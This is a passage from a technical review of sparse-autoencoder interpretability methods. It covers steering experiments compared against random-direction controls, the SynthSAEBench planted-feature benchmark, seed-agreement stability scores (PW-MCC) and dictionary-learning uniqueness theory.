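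| What the researchers pushed against | Answers | Invented codes | Very short or stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three chosen latents | 72 | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| The philosophy latent alone | 90 | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | 2,400 | 0.25% | 8.5% |
| Five other groups of three latents | 360 | 0% | 8.3 to 54.2% |

The invented codes are much more common with the chosen latents than with either null, so the size of the push alone does not explain them. But the chosen latents did less harm than the nulls on the more general measure of damage. The comparison with the nulls therefore supports a claim about one unusual kind of failure, and would contradict a claim that these latents are especially important for coherent writing.

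Even the narrower claim needs some caution. The program that counts invented codes looks for strings such as "Vc. 100+", which appears in one of the damaged recipes. If the researchers wrote the program after reading those recipes, it would be better at detecting this group's failures than the nulls' failures. Also, more than half of the seven flagged answers were responses to the same recipe prompt.

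The measure of damage can mislead in other ways. For one latent on metaphysical questions, philosophical words became rare at the highest coefficient, but 89 per cent of those answers were broken text, so this may not be another case where a label fails. A program that detects only stuck words can also miss text that repeats longer phrases. Some conditions had no stuck answers, yet their vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal.

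The study also searched for more cases like the disclaimer latent among 50 latents in Qwen, using 12,000 answers and a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one latent, whose answers were repeated words separated by commas. This result does not show that labels usually predict effects correctly, because the rule could not detect the original case and Qwen's text broke down at the strengths needed to change its style. The study shows that predictions based on a label can be wrong, but not how often.

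The zinc latents in Boltz-1 still need a causal test of this kind, since Jedryszek and Crook leave open whether the model uses them. A researcher could remove a zinc latent's contribution, as Jedryszek and colleagues did with their helix direction, and measure whether the cysteines and histidines around the zinc site move apart in the predicted structure. Suitable controls would be a random direction of the same size and another latent that fires on the same residues without distinguishing zinc sites. If all three changes moved the residues equally, the zinc latent would still match the zinc annotations, but there would be no evidence that Boltz-1 uses it to place the residues.

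## How do the checks perform when the true features are known?

If a stability check rejects a latent that an intruder test accepts, nobody can say in a real model whether the rejection was a mistake, because there is no full list of the features the model represents. Labelled categories such as those in Swiss-Prot cover only some of those features, so error rates measured against them are misleading.

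For example, suppose 600 of an SAE's 1,000 latents track real features, and curators have labelled half of those features. A stability check passes 500 of the 600 latents and 100 of the other 400, so it wrongly passes 25 per cent of the latents that track nothing. A researcher who has only the labels would count 700 latents as tracking nothing. If the check passes latents for labelled and unlabelled features at the same rate, 350 of those 700 pass, and the researcher would estimate the error rate at 50 per cent.

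Measuring a check's error rate requires a complete reference. Researchers have obtained one either by studying models of a system whose state they can compute in full or by generating artificial activations from features they chose.

### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on language models that had learned from transcripts of chess and Othello games. A program can replay any transcript and work out what is on every square, so no label is missing.

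Each SAE received two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the highest F1 that any latent reaches for each property of the board, such as "a knight on f3", averaged over all the properties. Board reconstruction measures how accurately the latents that indicate a property with very high precision can be used to predict the whole board in new games. A latent that fires on only some of the positions with a knight on f3 lowers coverage but can still help with reconstruction.

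These labels cover the whole board but not everything a chess model may represent, such as threats or openings, so a latent that matches no label could still be a real feature. The model may also represent the board in different terms from the labels. For example, a latent might fire when a square holds a piece that belongs to the player about to move, while the labels record whether the piece is black or white. If the two colours are equally common on that square and move equally often, the latent's F1 for "black piece here" is only 0.5, even though it tracks this property of the board perfectly.

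### Planting 16,384 features

Artificial data avo
ids both problems. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features.

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the most common feature fires on about 40 per cent of data points and the rarest on one in 2,000.
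2. Switch off any "child" feature whose "parent" is not firing, and allow at most one child of each parent to fire. "Dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal". This hierarchy covers 10,880 of the features, in 128 family trees.
3. Give each firing feature a strength, and add up the strengths multiplied by the features' directions.

On average, about 34 features fire on each data point. Their directions are random and nearly perpendicular, but a feature and its closest neighbour typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15, so the features interfere with one another.

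The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs on real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare its decoder directions with the planted ones by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For two sets of directions $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)\right|$$

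where $n$ is the size of the smaller set and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing. They also match each latent to its most similar planted feature and calculate F1 for how well the latent's firing follows that feature's. Neither score penalises an SAE for features it has no room for, so an SAE could score 1 on both while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

How well an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor guide to how well it recovers the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally in both reconstruction and recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs with equal reconstruction also recovered very different numbers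 of features.

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. To see why this reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell because it was using the overlap to fit the activations with the wrong latents.

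Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising the variance explained for most SAEs and slightly lowering F1. This fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge features that often fire together. When the strength of each feature varied more, SAEs recovered feature directions better (higher MCC) but detected firing less accurately (lower F1), because weak firings became hard to tell from interference.

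No SAE came close to the supervised classifiers' mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to a real limitation of current SAEs. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. They used labels to choose the best threshold for each classifier, but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation exceeded zero. Choosing thresholds for the latents in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

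### Does agreement between seeds track recovery?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, used planted features to test a stability check. They applied the MCC formula to the decoder directions of two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and called the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Researchers can calculate this score for any model. When the features are planted, the same formula also measures how well an SAE recovers them (GT-MCC, for "ground truth"). If the two scores are correlated, researchers can use agreement between seeds as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

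| Setting | Planted features | Latents | Recovery (GT-MCC) | Agreement (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Close to recovery |
| Equal numbers, ReLU with a penalty | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | Close to recovery |
| Too many latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With equal numbers, the two scores also moved together during training. For the ReLU SAE, both rose to a peak and then fell. But this experiment used only eight dimensions, where two sets of 16 random directions would have an MCC of roughly 0.6. The ReLU SAE's 0.63 is therefore close to chance, and the two scores agree there partly because neither can fall much lower. Large models avoid this problem because random directions in 768 dimensions score below 0.2.

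In the other two settings, agreement is lower than recovery, partly because of geometry. If two latents each have a cosine similarity $s$ to the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, their similarity to each other is about $s^2$. A recovery of 0.75 would then give an agreement of about 0.56, close to the measured 0.60, but a recovery of 0.95 would give 0.90, well above the measured 0.77. The gap in the second case probably comes from the spare latents, which different runs use differently. PW-MCC includes all 160 latents, while GT-MCC includes only the best 80.

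Song and colleagues conclude that PW-MCC works in practice as a lower bound on recovery. This depends on different runs making different errors. If every run learned the same mixture of a parent's direction and its child's, like the "lion" latent described earlier, the runs would agree perfectly on a latent that matches neither direction well. The planted features in these tests have no parents or children, so the tests could not reveal such errors. Calculating PW-MCC on SynthSAEBench, which has a hierarchy, would help show how often they occur.

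Song and colleagues also tested features of unequal frequency by dividing 800 features into ten groups, some much more common than others, and training SAEs with 80 latents. The common groups got more than their share of the latents. By their fitted formula, the most common group, with 34 per cent of the data, gets about 36 of the 80 latents, while the rarest, with 3 per cent, gets about two for its 80 features. In a larger version with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, pairs of matched latents that fired more often were also more alike. The average PW-MCC can therefore be high even when the rare features, which may be the interesting ones, are unreliable.

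On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. The result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 42 per cent of latents were shared, since many pairs can fall below 0.7 even when the mean similarity is 0.80.

### When is there only one right answer?

We can expect runs to agree only if the data have a single best explanation in terms of sparse features. The theory of dictionary learning, which is older than SAEs, gives conditions for this in terms of the "spark" of a set of directions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the spark as the smallest number of directions in the set that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero.

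In the earlier example, two latents have directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, and a third has a direction exactly halfway between them. No two of these directions are linearly dependent, but all three together are, so the spark is 3. One encoder could therefore use the first two latents where another used only the third.

If at most $s$ features are active at a time, a spark greater than $2s$ rules this out. Suppose two different sets of activations, $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, each with at most $s$ active features, gave the same result. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $A$,

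$$A\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{g}) = 0$$

The difference $\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{g}$ has at most $2s$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2s$ directions would be linearly dependent. This is impossible if the spark is greater than $2s$.

That argument assumes the directions are known. The stronger result is that the data also determine the directions, apart from their order and scale, if the data are varied enough. Two SAEs that met all the conditions would therefore have to learn the same latents.

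These conditions are hard to verify for a real SAE. If an SAE has 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, with 64 active at a time, its spark must exceed 128. The spark could be as high as 769, but checking directly that it exceeds 128 would mean testing about $10^{323}$ sets of 128 latents. A simpler check uses the fact that any $m$ directions are independent if no two have a similarity above $\mu$ and $(m-1)\mu < 1$. But even with a $\mu$ of 0.15, this guarantees uniqueness for at most three active features.

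Song and colleagues suggest an indirect test of whether the spark is large enough. A researcher decodes a sparse set of activations, feeds the result back through the encoder, and checks whether the same activations return. Success on every sparse set would show that it is, but in practice a researcher can try only a sample.

The requirement for variety is harder still to check, because it concerns the true features. The version of the theorem that Song and colleagues use guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of $s\binom{F}{s}^2$ data points, where $F$ is the number of latents. That comes to about 940,000 points for their experiment with 16 latents and three active features, and about $10^{363}$ for the larger SAE. Fewer points may be enough, since the TopK SAE recovered its 16 features from 50,000. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs do not achieve. Song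 and colleagues therefore treat a high PW-MCC on a real model as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

Uniqueness also doesn't mean that training will find the answer. SynthSAEBench's 16,384 directions almost certainly have a spark of 769, far more than its average of 34 active features requires, yet no SAE recovered its share of them perfectly. The benchmark also breaks other conditions of the theorem, since the SAEs are too small and a child never fires without its parent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows what the hierarchy does. If a parent has direction $\mathbf{u}$ and strength $a$, and its child has direction $\mathbf{v}$ and strength $b$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

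$$a\mathbf{u} + b\mathbf{v} = (a + \lambda b)\,\mathbf{u} + b\,(\mathbf{v} - \lambda\mathbf{u})$$

Each of the two latents fires on the same inputs in the left-hand and right-hand versions, but the child's decoder direction differs. An SAE that learned the right-hand version would score lower on MCC despite a perfect F1. Comparing decoder directions can therefore reject a latent that fires on exactly the right inputs.

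### From planted features to real models

Researchers design planted features to be linear and sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is mostly persuasive, and the rankings of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs match earlier results on language models, though the Matching Pursuit result was Chanin's own. But they estimate that the benchmark's features interfere with each other more than trillions of features would in a modern large model, so a method that fails the benchmark because of interference might do better on such a model.

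A good result on planted features transfers less well to real models, because nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list all of these among the settings they had to guess.

Real models show some of the behaviour that planted features would produce. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, if features are linear and sparse, an SAE too small to represent them all should still recover the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep those. In SAEs on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis. Some of the collections overlapped,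 which may explain part of the agreement between SAEs, but principal component analysis had the same advantage.

These results fit the theory but don't prove that such features exist, as the paper acknowledges. Many directions also remain unmatched. These could be rare features, mixtures, or parts of something that is not a single direction, such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2. PW-MCC could be low for that circle's latents even if every run had captured the circle. Neither Song and colleagues' tests nor SynthSAEBench plants such shapes. Levinson's toy model does have a known geometry, but Levinson used it to test a way of finding clusters, not the stability of latents. Planting circles among ordinary features would show how often a stability check wrongly rejects the latents that describe the circles.
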